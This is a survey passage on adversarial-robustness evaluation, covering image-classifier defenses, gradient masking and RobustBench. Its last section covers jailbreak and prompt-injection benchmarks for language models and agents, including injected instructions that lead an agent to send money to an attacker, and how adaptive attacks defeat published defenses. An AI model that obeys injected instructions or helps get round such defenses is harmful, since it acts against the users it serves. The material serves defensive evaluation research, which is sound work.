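The first ensemble's AutoAttack score is 17 points above the best score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and overstates the ensemble's robust accuracy by at least 70 points. The ensembles' order is also reversed between the two columns, so choosing by AutoAttack score would select the least robust one.

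AutoAttack's variant for randomized models uses only APGD with EOT, and Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack. Without Square Attack, the variant can't trigger AutoAttack's automatic warning.

Randomness alone doesn't explain the failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. The ensemble trained at 2/255 kept 64% accuracy under plain PGD, although its members averaged only 30% when attacked individually. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. Averaging gradients over random draws works when the individual gradients are informative, but not when they are masked.

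The training recipe masked gradients on all three datasets that Boytsov and colleagues tried, and researchers could use it without intending to deceive anyone. Boytsov and colleagues write that they had applied AutoAttack to randomized defenses without knowing that it could fail on such defenses.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more prominent randomized defense. Its network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and color changes. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers make their own predictions, since a change to the image that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax puts these predictions on a common scale and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one fooled layer can't decide the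 outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, measured with AutoAttack's randomized variant. They described the results as third on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and five points above the best model on CIFAR-100, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. They ran the randomized variant only at the end and didn't tune against it, but they had used AutoAttack's first two attacks for quick tests during development.

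Their results also show how much robust accuracy can depend on its definition. The headline figure, 71.88%, is the accuracy when the attacked images go through the network again. The same model gets 68.75% in a column that appears to be AutoAttack's running count, which counts an image as lost after one error. For a smaller network, the two figures are 64.06% and 44.53%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained versions of the defense with its public code and then attacked them. They used 100 test images and averaged the results over ten runs.

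| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred to the full model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples. CrossMax was masking gradients, and the examples found without it also worked on the complete model. All of these techniques existed before the defense.

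Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that attacks on their model produce changes people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target class is "cat", and that models with this property tend to be robust. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes did often look meaningful, but the model still had little robustness.

An earlier version of this re-evaluation contained an error and reported a robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, twenty times the budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

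Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense, which doesn't contradict the 14% for the public version. Some successful attacks had also changed what people saw. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes, too, classified an altered photograph of a house as a road.

The bug is an argument for standard suites. An adaptive attack is new code written for one model, and if it exceeds the perturbation budget, its result is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy. Many people have run AutoAttack's code on many models, so a bug like this would be less likely to go unnoticed there. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

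### Defenses that optimize for each image

Test-time defenses do extra computation on each image before classifying it. Some, called purification defenses, alter the image to remove a possible attack, while others adjust the network. The extra computation makes gradients difficult or slow for an attacker to compute.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10. All rows except the marked one use a budget of 8/255.

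| Defense | Earlier figure | Re-tested | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Control of layer outputs (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raising the loss for all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Repair guided by a discriminator | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
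| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP (score-based purification) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the nine defenses started from a network that was already robust, and none improved on it. Four of those five scored lower than the network alone, though for three the difference was at most two points, which is small for tests on about 1,000 images. The other four defenses started from networks with little or no robustness. Of these, ADP gained the most, but its score of 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves without slowing the model down.

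The anti-adversary defense is an unusually clear example of an attack gap. It changes each image to increase the network's confidence in the label it has already predicted. Apart from rare rounding errors, this can't change the label, so the exact robust accuracy is the same with and without the defense, and any measured gain is an increase in the attack gap. RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, gave 66.6% for both versions. APGD run on the plain network gave 63.7% for both, so the published 79.2% was more than 15 points too high.

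Some of the overestimates came from misusing AutoAttack. Several teams ran it on the underlying network and then tested the resulting images on the full defense. As with SODEF, many of these images were unchanged originals because AutoAttack had failed on them. For contrastive purification, this method gave 67.0%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues ran the same kind of test but kept the most damaging change found for every image, even if it hadn't fooled the underlying network, and got 63.9%. Attacking the full defense directly gave 58.4%.

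The most effective attack varied by defense. Croce, Gowal and colleagues assembled each attack from known techniques, but they could not offer a standard procedure that worked for all nine defenses.

### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, the diffusion-based defense mentioned earlier, is randomized and works at test time. Computing gradients through its whole cleaning process takes a lot of memory, so the AutoAttack evaluation that gave the 70.64% score used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving another differential equation. The accuracy of that gradient is limited by the accuracy of the numerical solver.

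Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the cleaning process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. The shorter process is small enough to compute gradients through directly, and close enough to the original for those gradients to guide an attack. This change lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84%, as reported earlier.

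They also compared PGD and AutoAttack using the better gradients. All models in the table use the same classifier architecture, and PGD includes EOT for the purification defenses.

| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| ADP | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's own purification method | 55.82% | 70.47% |

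AutoAttack is the stronger attack against the adversarially trained network but by far the weaker one against the other three defenses. DiffPure matches adversarial training under AutoAttack, and Lee and Kim's method beats adversarial training by seven points. If each defense is instead scored by the lower figure in its row, DiffPure is more than 16 points behind adversarial training and Lee and Kim's method is more than seven behind. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for defenses like DiffPure and their own.

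BPDA was even less effective here, although it had exposed the masking in MeanSparse. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA. GDMP, another diffusion defense, scored 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with better gradients. DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, scored 47.18% under BPDA and zero with better gradients. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had warned that BPDA can be weak against defenses with many repeated steps, because its approximation errors can add up over those steps.

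Purification also weakened networks that were already robust. One adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with diffusion purification in front of it, and to 52.97% when the purification used more noise.

Later work supports the lower figures for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification method, computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averaged over many random draws. It measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 41% to 46%, depending on the number and type of cleaning steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also agrees that the original evaluation overestimated the gain.

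### Models that may refuse to answer

A detection defense tries to recognize adversarial examples and reject them. The usual score is unsuitable because it counts every answer other than the correct class as an error, even a justified rejection. But counting every rejection as correct would give 100% to a model that rejects everything.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that covers both missed attacks and false alarms. Writing ⊥ for a refusal, the score is

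$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and }\ f(x_i+\delta)\in\{y_i,\bot\}\ \text{ for all }\delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

The model must classify the original image correctly and must either refuse or correctly classify every altered version. The definition is still generous, since the model can refuse any altered image without penalty, even if the alteration is harmless noise.

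AutoAttack isn't designed for this score. An attacker must make the model choose a wrong class without setting off the detector, but AutoAttack's losses use only the class scores. It may find changes that fool the classifier but set off the detector, and miss subtler changes that would fool both.

Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at half the budget. For example, suppose a detector is robust on a photograph x at a budget of 8/255, and an attacker has changed x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. The following procedure classifies x̂ correctly.

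1. Run the detector on x̂. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it refuses, search all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the class it names for that image.

The search must succeed, because x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, and within that distance the detector never outputs a wrong class. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

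The search would take far too long on a real network to produce a practical classifier, but the result can still be used to check whether a claim is plausible. A detector with 90% robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known robust accuracy at 4/255, without extra data, was about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

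This doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, since an extremely slow classifier might really be that robust. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does, and the conversion needs no more data than the detector did.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. The properties the detectors used to tell adversarial examples from natural images turned out not to be intrinsic to adversarial examples.

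### The argument over exclusion

These results support RobustBench's decision to exclude defenses that a standard suite can't measure reliably. On AutoAttack scores alone, the ensemble by Boytsov and colleagues would be first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere would be close to the top. Both have little robustness, so the ranking would mislead anyone using it to decide which ideas to pursue.

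Croce and colleagues concede in the RobustBench paper that their rules for excluding defenses could create "a potential bias of the community which discourages research in certain directions", but they see no alternative as long as reliable evaluation needs the restrictions. Croce, Gowal and colleagues, two of whom also helped found RobustBench, write that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". They still expect test-time defenses to produce real gains, perhaps by forcing attackers to use even more computation than defenders do.

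Randomness can also be useful. Randomized smoothing combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image to provide a probabilistic guarantee of robustness that doesn't depend on how good an attack is. A leaderboard that excludes all randomized models can't list this defense, despite its guarantee.

The boundary isn't entirely clear either. Croce, Gowal and colleagues class SODEF as a test-time defense because of its neural ODE, yet it is on the leaderboard. In 2021, RobustBench's founders named a standard test for test-time defenses as a possible next step, but the study of nine defenses a year later showed how hard one would be to create.

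Excluding a defense from the leaderboard also doesn't stop its AutoAttack score from being published and compared with those of ranked models. The DiffPure and Ensemble Everything Everywhere papers both include such comparisons. RobustBench corrected SODEF's score with a lower best-known figure, but it has no entry for DiffPure, so a reader of the DiffPure paper would have to find later studies to learn that the reported 70.64% is more than 20 points too high.

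## The 8/255 perturbation budget

Most of the CIFAR-10 scores in the preceding sections apply to an attacker who may change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. If a pixel has the values 200, 120 and 40, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48, which gives 17³ = 4,913 possible colors. The attacker may change every pixel at once, raising some values and lowering others. The difference between two neighboring pixels can therefore grow or shrink by up to 16 steps in each color, which is enough to create a faint edge or erase one.

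### Where the number came from

Goodfellow and colleagues tied the limit to the precision of image files. An ordinary file stores each color value in 8 bits and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a change that small. This argument supports a budget below 1/255, but in their MNIST experiments they used a quarter of the brightness range, reasoning that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

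Visibility then became the main reason for limiting the budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested budgets from 2 to 128 steps out of 255 on ImageNet photographs. Its later experiments used at most 16 steps because people would see such changes as slight noise, if they noticed them at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also states every budget in steps out of 255.

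Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 and gave no reason for choosing it. They wanted the allowed changes to reflect what people perceive as similar, and left better measures of similarity to future research. Their network became a standard target, and anyone who wanted a comparable figure had to use the same budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual choices for CIFAR-10 and say they know of no stated reason for such choices. They checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences, and 12 reported results for only one budget.

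RobustBench made 8/255 the rule for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues took all the benchmark's budgets from the literature, reasoning that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. The same rationale must also justify the budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.5 for L2 changes. The ImageNet budget may be lower because robustness is harder to achieve on larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, an image has 49 times as many color values as a CIFAR-10 image, so small changes can add up to a larger effect. Visibility can't explain the lower budget, since Kurakin and colleagues accepted changes of 16/255 on ImageNet photographs.

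The L2 budget of 0.5 allows larger changes to a few values than the 8/255 budget does. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by only about 2.3/255.

RobustBench marks seven of its 98 CIFAR-10 L-infinity defenses as using 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The difference could matter because the ranking is so close. TRADES, one of the seven, is at rank 67 with 53.08% robust accuracy, about 32 points below its accuracy on unchanged images. That is a loss of about 4 points per 1/255 of perturbation, so the missing 0.1/255 would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. If the official test used 0.031 as well as the training, a test at the full 8/255 could move TRADES below the network at rank 69, which has 52.84%.

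### Robustness curves that cross

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed reporting robustness at every perturbation budget instead of at one. The resulting curve starts at a model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs and falls as the budget grows.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 86% |
| 4/255 | 84% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 69% | 66% |
| 10/255 | 57% | 61% |
| 12/255 | 42% | 55% |
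| 16/255 | 17% | 44% |

A leaderboard at 8/255 puts defense A three points ahead of defense B. Their accuracy curves cross just before 9/255, and at 16/255 B's accuracy is more than twice A's. A is the better choice against weak attacks and B against strong ones, but the scores at 8/255 don't show this tradeoff.

Risse and colleagues found such crossings on real CIFAR-10 networks. The table converts their error rates under PGD to robust accuracy.

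| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst at 8/255. The networks are very small, and at least one was trained for a budget of only 2/255, so the top of RobustBench may be more stable. In principle, the order can change any number of times. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, it is possible to construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the second is more robust at every budget on the second list.

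### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget, so plotting the full curve of accuracy against budget requires a separate run for each point. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB gives the whole curve in one run because it looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. If the smallest change it finds for an image is 5/255, the image counts as robust at every smaller budget and as misclassified at 5/255 and above.

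In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined such attacks into ensembles. They first ran a pool of attacks on 17 robust models and recorded the smallest change any attack found for each image. They then built each ensemble step by step, each time adding the attack, or extra iterations of an attack, that brought the ensemble closest to the full pool's results relative to the computation it required. The largest ensemble uses up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. They tested it on 13 other models with 1,000 images each.

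At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the ensemble, which matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 models and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under L2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average, but none of those models were trained specifically for L2. On the study's four CIFAR-10 networks that were, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable on ordinary networks facing the type of perturbation they were trained to resist.

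To rank defenses without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each defense's curve. They turn this into an index by dividing it by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The table compares the index with robust accuracy at the standard L-infinity budget, both measured with the largest ensemble.

| Dataset | Network, by first author | At the standard budget | Index over all budgets |
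|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cui | 67.9% | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang | 67.8% | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal | 66.7% | 87.7 |
| ImageNet | Rodriguez-Munoz | 54.1% | 75.0 |
| ImageNet | Singh (one of three) | 54.0% | 83.9 |
| ImageNet | Chen | 45.3% | 74.1 |

Gowal's network trails the other two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 but has the largest area, so its curve must lie above theirs at some other budget. On ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz's network leads Chen's by almost nine points at 4/255, yet their areas are nearly equal because Chen's does better at larger budgets.

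Scionis and colleagues also report that all ten ImageNet models move by at least two ranks as the L-infinity budget varies, and that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five ranks under L2. These counts probably overstate the problem. At very large budgets, the models misclassify almost every attacked image, so their ranking depends on a handful of the 1,000 images. The L2 comparison also includes networks trained for other norms.

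The index is also partly arbitrary, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the attacks succeed on every image. That budget is far above 8/255, and some of the perturbations it allows may make an image unrecognizable. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the method doesn't faithfully evaluate defenses that mask gradients.

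### Altered images that people misread

Risse and colleagues compared 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that even the closest two from different classes differ by 0.27, or about 69 steps, in at least one color value. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 steps therefore can't turn one of these images into another from a different class. This doesn't show that 8/255 is too small to change what an image depicts, because an altered horse can stop looking like a horse without matching any existing photograph of a dog.

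Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether images altered to fool their own network, the current RobustBench leader, still show their original class. AutoAttack fools the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

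Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all the attacked images. The estimate assumes that people make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the network got right, and it counts about 1,675 of the other 2,629 as correct. The three people also mislabeled some of the unaltered originals, and their accuracy on the altered versions was about 25% lower than on the originals, so roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 missing points would be lost even without an attack.

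Their study of how robustness grows with scale gave a similar limit. They trained networks with different numbers of weights N and training images D, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, reduces to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but leave E unchanged, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. That is almost a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network, so this is a very long extrapolation. Its agreement with the estimate of human performance is suggestive, but that estimate is based on three raters from the same team and attacks on a single network.

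If the limit is real, the leader's 73.71% is about 16 points below the achievable maximum, rather than 26. Near that maximum, a network could raise its score partly by keeping the old label on an image that now shows something else. A score above the maximum would be suspicious. Among the randomized ensembles by Boytsov and colleagues, the one with the best AutoAttack score was already at the estimated human level, although it had little real robustness.

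The invalid images may also affect the ranking. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research that found attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Invalid images are therefore probably most common among the failures of the best models, which are ranked by small differences.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. This score overstates the network's robustness, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures, so every removal raised the score. Some of the removed photographs may also have other adversarial versions that people would still label correctly, in which case the network's failure was real. The list of 727 can't simply be reused for other entries, because AutoAttack alters the images differently for each network.

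### Changes that a simple detector can find

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because its traces are easy to detect. They used a Fourier transform to break each image into coarse and fine patterns, then trained simple classifiers on the strength of each pattern to tell attacked images from normal ones. A second detector did the same with the network's internal features. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that the detectors missed when they used a random forest, a vote among many decision trees.

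| Attack | Missed, using the image | Missed, using internal features |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CW attack (L2) | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 47.0% |

AutoAttack was also easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the image-based detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's successful attacks, compared with 4.3% at 64 by 64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack would pose little threat to a company with such a detector, and that results on CIFAR-10 may not apply to practical systems.

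These figures leave out the detector's false positives. Its overall score on CIFAR-10 implies that the image-based version also flagged about 8% of unaltered images, assuming the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered images.

The comparison between attacks is also uneven. The CW attack and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works, and tiny changes were enough because the network under attack had no adversarial training. AutoAttack's APGD and Square attacks freely use the whole budget, since a benchmark only tests whether a harmful change exists. Robust networks require larger changes, which might make CW and DeepFool easier to detect too. Even when Lorenz and colleagues gave AutoAttack its most favorable budget, other attacks did better against the detector. This suggests that AutoAttack is easier to detect partly because of how it alters images, and not only because of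 the size of the budget.

More importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, as a white-box attacker's would be. Earlier detectors have mostly failed against attackers who tried to evade them. The experiment shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to recognize, but not whether this holds for every successful attack within 8/255.

### For and against a shared budget

A common budget stops designers from picking the one at which their defense looks best. Risse and colleagues use their results to argue for reporting whole robustness curves, but those results also show how much freedom designers would have if each could choose a single budget. A fixed budget also lets researchers compare a network from 2024 directly with the one from 2017.

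The main objection is that few real attackers face a limit of this kind. Kurakin and colleagues point out that someone who holds a printed picture up to a camera can't control individual color values precisely, although many of their own adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed. They contrast their method with an attack on face recognition that uses printed glasses frames. That attack changes only the pixels on the frames but may change them by a large amount, which a budget of 8/255 forbids. Li and colleagues also found that high robust accuracy within the budget is weak evidence of robustness to some attacks that no norm limits.

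Croce and colleagues accept much of this. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Even "necessary" may be too strong at 8/255, because a classifier that matched human perception exactly would fail on some of the invalid images.

These objections don't justify replacing 8/255 with another single budget. A smaller budget would produce fewer invalid images but would hide how defenses perform under larger perturbations. Keeping 8/255 for continuity and also publishing accuracy at other budgets would show where the defenses' curves cross, but it would not account for attackers who ignore norms.

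### Training at exactly the tested radius

Mądry and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues all trained their CIFAR-10 networks at the budget used in the test. This doesn't inflate the score in either sense defined earlier, because the attack should be no more likely to miss adversarial examples, and the network should do about as well on new images from the same source. The match is deliberate in RobustBench. Croce and colleagues repeat a criticism of an earlier benchmark for testing models under threat models other than those they had been trained for.

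A network can meet the specification yet fail on slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues describe how training could shift the decision boundary until it lies just beyond the tested radius from most images. The network would pass the test without serving its purpose, and its robustness curve would drop suddenly after that radius. They saw the curve's slope change near the training budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and thought this could be a sign of overfitting to the threat model. The MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, trained at 0.3, also loses accuracy sharply soon after 0.3.

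Neither group reports such a drop on CIFAR-10, so training at 8/255 there looks more like meeting a specification than overfitting to it. However, this evidence comes from older networks. Testing the current top-ranked defenses at 10/255 and 12/255 would show whether any loses accuracy much faster than others with the same score at 8/255.

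## Fixed prompt sets for testing language-model defenses

Language models have no counterpart to the 8/255 budget, but researchers test language-model defenses much as they test image classifiers, on public benchmarks that a designer can run before publishing. Most attention goes to two threats, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt meant to make the model produce something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or other data that the model reads while working for an honest user. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds, so lower is better.

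*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common practice to test language-model defenses on a fixed list of known attack prompts. Such a list is an even more static target than AutoAttack.

### What three benchmarks fix

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) fixes a set of 510 harmful requests, and each attack method produces its own prompts for them. A fixed judge, usually a language model trained for the purpose, decides whether the tested model's answer complies with the request. The benchmark also fixes the length of the answers, because under earlier scoring rules length could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

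HarmBench reserves 410 of its requests for testing and forbids designers to tune on them. This guards against overfitting to the requests but not to an attack, since designers may train against any attack method using other requests. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one automated attack. That attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time on their model, compared with 30.2% on Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model against it. When results were averaged over a larger set of attacks, their model ranked third in robustness, behind two versions of Llama 2.

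*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) based its leaderboard on RobustBench's code, and five of the researchers had also helped create RobustBench. The benchmark pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and flags any model that refuses more than 90% of the harmless ones. It also stores the prompts that people supply when they submit attacks, so others can run them against a new model or defense.

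*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. It combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals in four simulated environments, giving 629 test cases. Code then inspects the environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent money to the attacker. *AgentDojo* does not use a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

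| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | jailbreaks | jailbreaks | prompt injection |
| Fixed requests or tasks | 510 harmful requests | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals |
| Attack texts | produced by each attack method | stored, with new ones welcome | a few supplied, with new ones welcome |
| Who decides success | mostly a model | a model | code |

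AgentDojo has changed since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. *agentdojo inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalog, adds attacker goals and another environment. Two papers that report AgentDojo scores may therefore have used different test cases.

### Why a stored prompt is weaker evidence than AutoAttack

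AutoAttack's code is fixed, but it searches for new perturbations on every model. A stored prompt was usually found by searching against some other model, and it isn't adjusted when a new defense blocks it. The equivalent for images would be to save the altered images from an attack on one network and test every later network on them. Several teams with test-time defenses did something close to this when they ran AutoAttack on the underlying network without the defense, and their robustness scores were too high.

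In their first set of results, Chao and colleagues tested defenses by rerunning the prompts that had worked on each undefended model. The table gives success rates for the attack that was strongest on average.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| SmoothLLM | 68% | 0% | 4% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | 88% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| Erase-and-Check | 24% | 25% | 8% | 10% |

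All 90 prompts stopped working on Llama-2 when it was defended by SmoothLLM, which runs the model on ten randomly altered copies of the prompt. This zero success rate applies only to those prompts. An attacker who knew about SmoothLLM would look for others, and the results for Vicuna and GPT-4 make it likely that some would work. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that reused prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and that a proper test needs adaptive attacks.

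A stored list of prompts also makes it harder to distinguish overfitting to the test requests from overfitting to an attack. Each prompt is usually written for one request, so testing on new requests also requires new attack texts, and either change could explain a worse result.

When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, they contrasted the injection attacks of the time, which were mostly generic, with AutoAttack, which optimizes against the model under test. They added that even a strong optimizing attack isn't enough, because it is "extremely easy to build non-robust defenses that thwart any specific attack". They therefore designed AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks. However, they tested four defenses themselves using one generic attack.

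The best of those four, a tool filter, lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. The agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and can use no others afterwards. This result may hold up better than most because the filter doesn't have to recognize attacks. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's goal. In the rest, no wording of the injection should succeed, provided that the agent chose only the tools it needed. That is closer to a certificate than to an attack result, though it covers only these attacker goals and only tasks whose tools the agent can choose in advance.

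### Static and adaptive results on AgentDojo

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks directly in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven published defenses and their own, RETA, on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The five static attacks use fixed wordings, while the six adaptive attacks use automated attackers that revise their attempts against the defense being tested.

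| Defense | Static, average | Static, highest | Adaptive, average | Adaptive, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 33.6% | 27.9% | 50.0% |
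| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 45.7% | 28.3% | 52.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

PIGuard, a filter that classifies the text an agent retrieves, has the lowest average of the seven published defenses under static attacks and the highest under adaptive ones. The same happened on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where PIGuard had the lowest average under static attacks (2.5%) and the highest under adaptive ones (18.8%). Anyone choosing among the seven by static score would have picked the one that did worst against adaptive attacks.

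The static and adaptive columns don't cover the same cases, however. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose those 40 because the undefended model had already failed on them under at least one simple attack. Part of the increase could therefore come from easier targets.

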